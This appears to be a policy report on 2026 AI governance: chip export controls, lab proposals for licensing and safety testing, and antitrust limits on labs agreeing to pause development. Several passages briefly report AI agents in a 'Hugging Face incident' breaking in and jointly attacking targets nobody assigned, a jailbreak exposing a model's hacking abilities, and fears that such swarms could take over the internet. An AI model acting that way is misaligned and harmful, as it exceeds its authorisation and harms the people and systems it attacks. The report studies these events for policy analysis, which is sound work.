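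Huang's account became more cautious within two days. He wrote to House investigators that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge", but told the Senate only that he "did not believe" it was doing so. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, points out that a later finding of diversion would not necessarily contradict the Senate statement.

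None of this shows how many chips smugglers have moved. At $25,000 each, $1 billion of diverted chips would be about 40,000 chips, compared with perhaps 96,000 that Nvidia sold legally to China in its best-documented quarter. If one large customer could divert that many, the official licence figures would be a poor guide to China's computing power.

Congress responded by returning to the annual defence bill. On 8 December the House version included three export-control bills, and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass them within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Faisal describes what they would do:

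- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block other licences.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chip-making machines, including those from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

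Location tracking is the narrowest of these measures because it targets smuggling without reducing legal sales. Days before the hearing, Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install its tracking software, although Huang conceded that not every customer or country would accept it.

### Do controls backfire?

Huang's main argument against strict controls is that the United States benefits when the world builds its AI on American technology. If Chinese developers write their software for Nvidia's chips, switching will be hard, and Chinese chip makers will have fewer customers to learn from. Kessler made a similar argument for the January rule, saying that H200 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Huang told senators that American companies should be able to sell older chips abroad if the government permits it.

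Events in 2026 count against this argument, at least for China, because Beijing rationed the H200 when the United States offered it. A government that has decided to replace American chips will not become dependent on them just because Washington permits their sale. Nvidia could reply that years of controls had already taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers. That may well be true, and a reason to regret those controls, but it does not suggest that lifting them now would restore Nvidia's position. The argument is stronger for countries that have not yet chosen a supplier, because strict American rules could send their buyers to Huawei.

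If controls on chips encourage China to make its own, the MATCH Act's limits on chipmaking machines could slow it down. China objects to both kinds of limit. In July, Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). This suggests that China expects the limits to hurt, though a government would also object to a symbolic insult.

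### What each side's interest explains

Nvidia and Anthropic both have a financial interest in the positions they take on chip exports. Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that selling them abroad makes America stronger. Anthropic argues that withholding them makes America safer, and it competes with the labs that would use them. Either company could be sincere, and the one with more money at stake could still be right. Their interests don't settle whether controls work, which depends on the extent of smuggling, what Chinese factories can make and how much computing power dangerous uses require.

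Income also doesn't predict some of the positions. Like Amazon, Google runs a cloud and designs its own chips, but it took no position on the GAIN AI Act. Microsoft opposed Nvidia on that bill, then joined Nvidia eight months later in the open letter defending open-weight models.

Huang's admission about smuggling is better evidence than Nvidia's earlier denials because it hurt the company's case, even though he gave it under oath and during a federal investigation. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he also endorsed the principle that America should "always have access to the most advanced chips first". Nvidia had lobbied a year earlier against a bill to make that principle law. One can hold a principle and oppose a particular way of enforcing it, but Nvidia had already told investors to expect no revenue from China by the time Huang endorsed this one.

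## Would licensing and safety testing protect the largest labs from competition?

Chip controls mainly affect foreign competitors. A licensing or testing rule would also apply to American companies, including the labs that ask for it. It would therefore protect the largest labs only if it hurt their competitors more. That depends on what the rule costs, which companies it exempts, and whether anyone can use it to stop a release.

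### From licences to tests

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he would set up an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. He also said that new rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source developers. But in March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a voluntary partnership, and that May Altman told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before a release would be disastrous. In early 2026 he said the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026).

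Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. Its July 2025 proposal would have required large developers to publish how they test and secure their models and to protect whistleblowers, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. By June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted tests to be mandatory and the government to be able to block releases. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. He thinks the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, ended that uncertainty.

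OpenAI wanted licensing less in 2025, after DeepSeek and others had caught up, than in 2023, when it had a clear lead. If its main aim had been to exclude competitors, it should have wanted licensing more. The change of government may explain the shift, since the Trump administration was hostile to licensing. Anthropic's record fits market protection more easily, because its demands grew stricter as its annualized revenue rose from roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026. But the discovery that Amodei cites came in the same months, so it is unclear from the timing whether revenue growth or the discovery changed the company's mind.

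### Four proposals in six weeks

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026. Khan (2026) reviews it clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. On 10 June Anthropic (2026) published a framework alongside Amodei's essay. In the Financial Times on 1 July, Altman proposed an international forum, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Two weeks later Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

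| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a release | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI before release; private auditors every year | Nobody | All but the most capable models, with no threshold given |
| Anthropic's framework | Independent evaluators, perhaps later a government agency | A government agency, perhaps only through a court | Developers with no model above 10^25 training operations, and those with at most $500 million in AI revenue and $1 billion in research spending |
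| Altman's forum | Experts the forum brings together | Left open, though rule-breakers could lose access to the technology | Left open |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body itself, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first; later a model would have to pass before its US launch | Models that score below set benchmarks |

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* called the three executives' plans "remarkably similar", but they differ on whether a testing body could block releases. This difference matters most for competition, because a body that can only publish its findings could not keep a newcomer off the market. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would evaluate the most capable models and recommend changes, but the developer would decide what to do. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.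 Khan objects that the rule would constrain developers least when the agency was busiest. The same weakness would make the rule less effective at keeping competitors out.

OpenAI's blueprint includes no power to block, so it relies on publicity and on liability after harm occurs. It rejects "blanket safe harbors" from liability but sets no standard for when a company would have to pay. Two months before the blueprint, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, opposed by Anthropic, that would shield frontier developers from liability for some of the worst harms, including those from chemical or biological weapons (Fortune, 2026).

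Anthropic's framework is more tentative than Amodei's comparison with aircraft regulation suggests. Axios wrote that he wanted an agency able to block releases from the first day, but the framework lists ways to do this as options and says policymakers could begin with a lighter approach. In the version with the most safeguards, the agency would have to show a court that a company had skipped a required report, used an unqualified or rushed evaluator, or released a model that an assessment had found to pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency's own opinion of the risk would not be enough. Unlike under a licence, a developer would not have to wait for permission before each release.

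Hassabis's plan could end up closest to licensing. Labs would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, but once the tests had been shown to work, every frontier model would have to pass them to enter the American market. The industry would probably provide most of the money, so established labs would be paying the body that decided whether a newcomer could sell. Hassabis would give independent experts and open-source representatives seats on its board, which would limit the labs' influence if those members had enough votes. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said he hoped to have the body running within months.

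### What compliance costs, and what an exemption changes

If tests, audits and reports cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in annual sales would spend 2 percent of its revenue on them. A company with $68 billion in annual sales, Anthropic's pace in the third quarter of 2026, would spend about 0.015 percent. The smaller company would spend 136 times as much per dollar of sales, and with a 10 percent profit margin, compliance would take a fifth of its profit.

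The state laws spare smaller companies most of this cost. California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same revenue threshold. Illinois's SB 315 follows the same pattern and adds a yearly independent audit for large frontier developers from 2028. A start-up with $20 million in sales would not have to pay for such an audit, and the 2 percent in the example is roughly the most any covered company would pay.

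Anthropic's thresholds have a similar effect. A developer would have duties only if it trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. A $10 million cost would therefore be less than 2 percent of a covered company's revenue or less than 1 percent of its research budget. Anthropic's 2025 proposal set the revenue threshold at about $100 million, where the same cost would have been about 10 percent of revenue. A company trying to burden small competitors would lower the threshold, but Anthropic raised it fivefold.

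Because a developer has to meet both conditions, the lower computing threshold covers more models from large companies without reaching small ones. Anthropic had called California's 10^26 threshold an acceptable starting point that might miss some powerful models.

These exemptions weaken the mechanism of market protection that Salop and Scheffman described. If the rivals are exempt, their costs stay the same, the price does not rise, and the large lab has only raised its own costs.

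A rule with exemptions could still favour the largest labs in other ways. Once a company's revenue passes $500 million, it owes the full $10 million, and at a 10 percent profit margin it needs another $100 million in sales to earn that back. Khan calls OpenAI's version a "tollbooth" at the entrance to the frontier. The cost is modest for a company growing quickly, but it might persuade a slower-growing one to sell itself to a larger lab.

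Delay could cost a newcomer much more than paperwork, because it has nothing to sell until its first model is tested, while an established lab can keep selling its current models. If the newcomer's model would bring in $500 million a year, a 30-day wait would postpone about $41 million in sales, four times the assumed cost of compliance. The delay would also give competitors a month to respond.

Exempting less capable models from safety tests may not keep their developers from losing sales, because customers may require the tests anyway. Hassabis expects the label of frontier lab to "carry significant prestige". If he is right, a bank or hospital might refuse to buy any model that had not passed the frontier tests, even one that was exempt because it was less capable and posed no danger.

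The largest technology suppliers gained market share after an earlier regulation, the European Union's data protection law (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, followed more than 27,000 websites and found that within a week they had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 percent for European visitors. The sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in that market rose by 17 percent, largely to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janßen and colleagues, found a larger effect among 4.1 million apps in Google's store. About a third of the apps disappeared, and launches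 of new ones fell by half.

The GDPR applied to small companies as well as large ones, so these results are a better guide to an AI law without exemptions than to SB 53. They still suggest that customers could drop small AI companies under a law like SB 53, because many websites dropped small suppliers without a regulator ordering them to.

The state laws passed so far have probably cost the leading labs little. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. OpenAI's Lehane (2026) warns in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that a patchwork of differing state laws would divert resources from safety, "especially at start-ups and small companies". But those companies are mostly exempt from the three laws he praises, and the patchwork would mainly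 burden companies like his own.

### The unofficial licences of June 2026

While the labs were publishing their plans, the Trump administration created something close to licensing without a new statute. An executive order in early June asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Then Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about a jailbreak that could expose the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports that officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and its sister model Mythos. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic took them offline entirely.

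Later that month the administration pressed OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved partners, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). On 26 June it let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies. Fable 5 returned in early July, and soon afterwards OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely after its own negotiations.

Industry executives did not describe this as protection. One told Politico anonymously that it amounted to "a de facto European-style licensing regime". A former Commerce Department adviser said the restrictions would soon hurt the companies' profits. An adviser to several labs said they were afraid the White House would retaliate if they pressed it for clearer rules.

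The order seems to have done limited direct damage to Anthropic. It covered only two of the company's models, and 19 days of total revenue at May's annualized rate of $47 billion came to about $2.4 billion. By August the annualized rate had reached $65 billion, according to Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. A similar order could have cut off all the revenue of a newcomer with a single model.

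In the short run, the restrictions probably helped the two labs' competitors. American developers behind the frontier faced no comparable restrictions, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 about two weeks after Fable's return. Over time, negotiated rules could favour large labs, which can send their executives to Washington and already know the officials. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* quotes Altman calling the talks "a very productive process", but a small company without such contacts might find them less productive.

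The June episode also showed that a company could use a safety warning to harm a competitor, a danger that a testing law could reduce. Officials had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be to warrant action. Axios warned that the future of AI might depend on "who can get the government's attention first". Amazon's warning did concern a competitor, since Amazon sells its own AI models, but sabotage is an unlikely motive because Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest investors.

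Labs could therefore want a formal process because it would be more predictable, whether or not it hurts anyone else. This helps explain why an industry association was asking for one by late June, but it cannot explain OpenAI's blueprint or Amodei's essay, because both came out before the government acted against Fable.

### The capture charge and the replies

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen described AI executives who ask for regulation as what Yandle called bootleggers, who would profit from a cartel of "government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source competition. When Amodei published his essay in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that he would face the same accusation. David Sacks was among those who made it, saying that Anthropic was using fear to obtain strict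 rules that only it could easily meet. He called the proposed agency "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that it would cause long waits for approval and handicap the United States against China.

Sacks predicts that testing could give Anthropic a monopoly at home and that it could let Chinese labs overtake American ones. The two are unlikely to happen together while American businesses remain free to use Chinese models, because customers would leave a slow and expensive monopolist for a better Chinese model. The monopoly charge is stronger if testing comes with limits on Chinese models, which Amodei says he does not want.

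Eric Miller, a consultant, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that licensing and safety testing would protect the largest labs, because only rich companies could afford the tests and a ten-person start-up could not manage the paperwork. Anthropic's framework would exempt that start-up unless it had extraordinary revenue or research spending. Miller is more persuasive on open-weight models. If tests kept these models off the market, many businesses would have to buy access from a company like Anthropic, and the exemption would not help them if the model's developer was too large to qualify.

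Amodei answered in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He pointed to the exemptions for companies below certain levels of revenue or spending. These exemptions support his claim on the cost of compliance, but they are weaker evidence on open weights. He favours rules that leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks, which could mean anything from a light test to a near-ban.

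Defenders of the labs also point out that the proposed rules would bind the labs themselves. That alone is weak evidence, because a dominant firm may gladly accept rules that burden its rivals more. The evidence is stronger if the rules also exempt those rivals or include a penalty that would hurt the leader most. A power to block the most capable models is such a penalty. Two days after Amodei asked for such a power, a cruder version of it was used to block two of Anthropic's own models.

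The critics have money at stake too. Sacks invests in AI, and Andreessen's firm backs start-ups that benefit from cheap models and few rules. Kahn answers Sacks that food safety rules are easier for big chains to follow, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The public is surely better off with those rules. But a restaurant costs far less to open than a frontier lab, and losing one competitor does more harm in a market with only about five leading producers.

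Suspicion of the labs continued into the winter. In October a leaked draft bill put Anthropic on the defensive, according to *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026). When the labs asked for limits again in December, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the labs might simply want to block new competitors.

### Massachusetts: two labs, two kinds of audit

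A dispute in Massachusetts shows how much testing each lab will accept for itself. In July 2026 the state Senate passed an economic development bill that would require leading AI labs to undergo an independent review of catastrophic risks at least every 120 days and a yearly check that they follow their own safety rules. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that the reviewers would look for dangers that could kill or seriously injure 50 people or do $1 billion in property damage. The public would see the findings, but the state could not use them to halt AI development.

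Anthropic called the Massachusetts AI safety bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI and Google oppose it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, which summarises The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI asked legislators to follow Illinois, where an auditor checks once a year that a lab has kept to its own guidelines and made the required disclosures. OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to a car inspection and the Massachusetts review to taking the engine apart. OpenAI also warned that the Massachusetts reviews would delay models that could defend against cyberattacks.

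Neither approach would keep out start-ups, because both apply only to leading labs. The Senate text could still give Anthropic an edge over OpenAI and Google if Anthropic already does more of the required testing than they do. But Anthropic is supporting more frequent reviews than it proposed, since its framework asks for risk reports only every six months. OpenAI's warning about delay is plausible to the extent that the reviews would occupy the staff who prepare releases. However, the reviews would run on a fixed schedule, and a lab could launch without a favourable result.

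OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would require independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Trahan, the bill's co-sponsor, describes it in *What They're Saying* as a tiered system with audits for the largest developers. OpenAI's objection in Massachusetts is therefore partly about who makes the rules, and partly about whether an auditor should judge how dangerous a model is or only whether the company complies.

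The Massachusetts House passed its version of the bill without any AI provisions. In early December, negotiators from the two chambers were still trying to agree on a text, and the bill will lapse if they don't agree by 5 January 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

### Designs that leave room for competitors

An auditor whom a lab chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic suggests that developers pay into a common fund, agencies rate the evaluators, and highly rated ones be randomly assigned to developers. This would stop a large lab from shopping for a lenient evaluator or gaining influence over one as its best customer. Khan questions whether private evaluators are necessary. With only about five frontier developers, the government could test the models itself, which might be quicker to arrange and easier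 to keep independent.

Government testing would need money and staff. CAISI had an operating budget of $15 million in mid-2026, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it needed $84 million a year for the tasks the administration had assigned it. A draft House bill implied about $100 million, which would pay for testing ten developers at $10 million each. Public funding would remove the fixed cost of testing for newcomers without exempting them, so a small company that had built something dangerous would still be tested.

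Thresholds based on measured ability would match a model's danger more closely than thresholds based on revenue or computing power. They would exempt a rich company with a weak model but cover a poor one whose model could help design a virus. Hassabis would define frontier models by benchmarks that the standards body updates regularly, and Anthropic says a capability threshold may make sense as dangerous models become cheaper to train. However, somebody has to test a model to learn whether the rule covers it. A short, free screening test could settle most cases, but a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold.

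Testing models on a schedule would reduce the harm from delay. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University, told Axios that regulators should assess the most capable models inside each company every quarter or so, instead of making release the main checkpoint. She worries that commercial pressure would rush any test before a launch. Her approach would also spare newcomers from waiting to launch while their competitors keep selling, and it would cover models that a lab uses only internally. It would be less useful for open-weight models unless the assessment came before publication, because nobody can recall published weights.

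When a test comes before release, a deadline limits the queues that Sacks fears. OpenAI would let the developer release the model if CAISI missed the deadline, while Khan suggests a short extension instead. The extension is safer, but it should have a firm limit, and the agency should not be able to give the largest labs priority. Anthropic's framework would forbid treating developers differently for reasons unrelated to their models' risks or evaluation results, and would let a company quickly challenge a decision in court.

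The choice of tests could matter more than any of these rules. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its methods with the frontier labs and use measurements that the labs supply. Khan warns that a neutral law based on benchmarks written by the industry is in effect an industry regime. She recommends that the methods be published and independently validated, and that the public body write the final version. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) also proposes including governments and civil society in writing any international standards. Some test questions have to stay secret so that developers don't train their models on them. Newcomers can't check secret questions for bias towards the incumbents' models, so reviewers with no stake in any lab would have to do it.

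## Should competitors be allowed to agree to slow down together?

A testing law can hold back one model at a time, but in 2026 several lab leaders began to argue that all the frontier labs might have to slow down and that none could do so alone. American law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, so the labs would need a government order or permission. Critics see the request for permission as a bid to form a cartel, a group of competitors that agree to limit competition among themselves.

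### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the oldest federal antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, a test known as the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, meaning they will not consider any justification. These include agreements to fix prices and agreements to limit output, which make buyers pay more because all the sellers together offer less.

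During a pause in training, labs would keep selling their existing models, but customers would have to wait for better ones. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, counts agreements to limit product development as output restrictions. A court that agreed would find the pause illegal without considering whether it had prevented a disaster.

Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, examines a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on that model and notifies other developers, who stop work on similar ones. They resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk is small if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, because Section 1 requires an agreement, but high if the labs sign a contract to pause. Another option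 is for each lab to hire the same auditor to run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead thinks that would be easier to defend than a contract between the labs, although one lab's failed test would still hold up another lab's product.

Commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an illegal agreement.

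The labs could lose even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the labs. But the labs would still have to plan for years of litigation, with private plaintiffs seeking three times their losses.

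*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also discusses market allocation and the sharing of sensitive information. Two labs would be allocating the market if, for example, one agreed to hold back its coding models and the other its biology models, so that each had a field to itself. Sharing sensitive information is harder to avoid, because a lab that reports a failed test also reveals something about when it will release its next product.

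Looser cooperation can raise similar problems. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave a consortium of more than 40 companies exclusive access to Claude Mythos Preview to repair flaws in important software. Madhavi Singh, writing in the online journal ProMarket, warned that companies outside the group, such as smaller cybersecurity firms, would fall behind, and that the exchange of information could break the law.

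### How the question became live

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In an essay on AI systems that could design their own successors, the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, said it expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It added that a credible pause would need rules on what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

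The "Pacing the Frontier" statement followed on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. By the next day, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs had signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they wanted the option to pause rather than a pause itself. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

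The labs may lawfully lobby together for a compulsory slowdown. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about railroads that had campaigned for laws against their competitors, the truckers, that the Sherman Act does not cover joint attempts to influence legislation. The labs might still need an antitrust exemption to arrange a slowdown among themselves.

In September Amodei went further than the statement he had signed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that labs must slow down now, because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He was also alarmed by how the agents in the Hugging Face incident had worked together to attack targets nobody had given them. Within 6 to 12 months, he feared, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

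- each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress;
- democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

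By 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Altman and Musk had responded favourably to Amodei's essay, but praising a competitor's essay is not an agreement, and the plaintiffs will need evidence that the companies committed to something. Anthropic's June statement is a bigger problem for the defence, because a promise to pause if others do resembles an offer that a competitor could accept.

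### What the labs have asked for

Congress could pass an exemption that protects labs from lawsuits. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, can publish guidance on when they would sue, but that would not stop consumers or state attorneys general from suing.

In a 2024 submission to a federal agency, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety coordination current antitrust law permits. By September 2026, according to Stan, Amodei was writing that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver. A waiver goes further than the guidance Anthropic had requested, though the word alone does not establish who would grant it or what it would cover. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Employees of Google and Meta signed the July statement, but it is a call for tools to pace development, not for an exemption, and it does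 not represent their employers' positions.

Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The two reports may describe different proposals. An exemption for warning competitors about a dangerous model would leave most of antitrust law intact, but one that covered agreements to limit development would permit the conduct that antitrust law is mainly meant to prevent.

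Gold also reported that the labs lobbied on antitrust in the third quarter, the same quarter as the July statement and Amodei's September essay. The timing makes permission to coordinate a likely subject of that lobbying, but it does not rule out others.

The administration was unsympathetic. In September the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

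The civil subpoenas that the FTC sent to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October concerned consumer protection, not a suspected cartel. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The FTC planned to question executives as well, and to send demands to outside AI organisations later. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) had reported two weeks earlier that the investigation extended to METR, an evaluator that Amodei had suggested for checking on the labs.

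### The cartel objection

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion has a sound economic basis. Suppose two labs each earn $30 billion a year from their current models and spend $10 billion a year developing the next ones. Neither can stop development alone, because its customers would leave for the other's better model. If both stop for a year, each keeps its customers and saves $10 billion. Their customers get no improvement that year, and the world becomes safer only if the labs use the time to improve safety.

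Axios described the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off slowing down together but anyone who slows down alone loses. Members of a cartel face the same dilemma, because each would earn more if they all held back but each is tempted to cheat. The labs therefore cannot show that an agreement would serve the public just by explaining why they need one. They also need evidence about the danger and about what they would do during the pause.

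The leader in a race has another reason to want the race slowed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei made his proposal. The company was preparing to go public and had made a profit two quarters in a row. A cartel also has to keep outsiders from taking the customers it neglects, and the outsiders here would include Chinese developers. Amodei wants to keep export controls while the labs slow down, which would help hold those developers back.

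The details of Anthropic's proposal count against the charge. In August Amodei said the company's preferred form of pacing would restrain only the very best models and let developers who are catching up continue. Such a slowdown would shrink the leaders' advantage over smaller American competitors. The critics would have a stronger case if the labs wanted to bind everyone, or if they refused to let outsiders check how they used the time.

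### Would one lab's pause only help its rivals?

The labs reply that slowing down alone would achieve little. The Anthropic Institute wrote that a pause by one company would change who is in front without giving society a way to decide what should happen next. If the least cautious developers caught up, everyone might be less safe. Felstead cites the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked all labs to pause training for six months. The letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused.

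Since then, labs have paused briefly on their own. Altman said the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A lab can evidently delay somewhat without an agreement, so the claim that nobody can slow down alone is too strong. There is better support for the claim that slowing down alone would do little good. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

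The labs' argument also counts against a pause that covers only American companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the point in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Amodei hopes a slowdown could delay critical levels of capability by a year or two. But Britain's AI Security Institute put the leading open-weight models only four to seven months behind the frontier. If American labs worked at half speed for a year while Chinese labs kept up their pace, the Americans would lose about six months of their lead, which could be all of it. A slowdown as long as Amodei wants would therefore need either China's participation or export controls that work much better than they have so far, though a pause of a few weeks to fix a particular flaw would need neither.

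### Telling a safety pause from a cartel

Even if labs promised never to discuss prices, agreeing to delay better products could keep prices up. In *Joint Public Inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission*, Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, calls for safe harbours (conditions under which the agencies would ordinarily not sue) for joint safety testing and technical standards. These would not cover "naked" agreements on price or output, meaning ones that serve no legitimate joint project. A bare promise to stop training would probably count as naked, though a pause tied to a safety programme might not.

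An end date would limit the harm if the labs turned out to be protecting their profits. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses. The act now excludes agreements that restrict output, but Felstead would cover restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, respond to a specific trigger such as a newly found dangerous ability, and are public, temporary and open to review. The labs should not decide whether to renew these restrictions, because a temporary pause could then easily become permanent.

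An outside inspector who confirmed only that the labs had stopped development would be as useful to a cartel as to a safety pact, because a cartel also wants proof that its members have stopped producing. For outside verification to help, the inspector would also have to confirm that the danger is real and that the labs are working to reduce it. Evaluators with the same access as employees could do this. OpenAI's opposition to the frequent independent reviews proposed in Massachusetts makes its support for pacing somewhat less convincing.

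Government supervision is the most useful safeguard, because it takes the decisions to start and end a pause away from the companies that might profit from them. The lightest form is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan, though the letter does not prevent a later lawsuit. Singh notes that the department issued several such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate.

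General guidance would help more companies. The agencies withdrew their old guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, and in February 2026 they asked the public whether to write new ones. Felstead would exempt warnings about dangerous models from antitrust law, copying a 2015 law that does this for the exchange of information about cyber threats. Some lawyers may consider even that exemption unnecessary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) invited contributors to argue that existing law can already recognise genuine safety cooperation.

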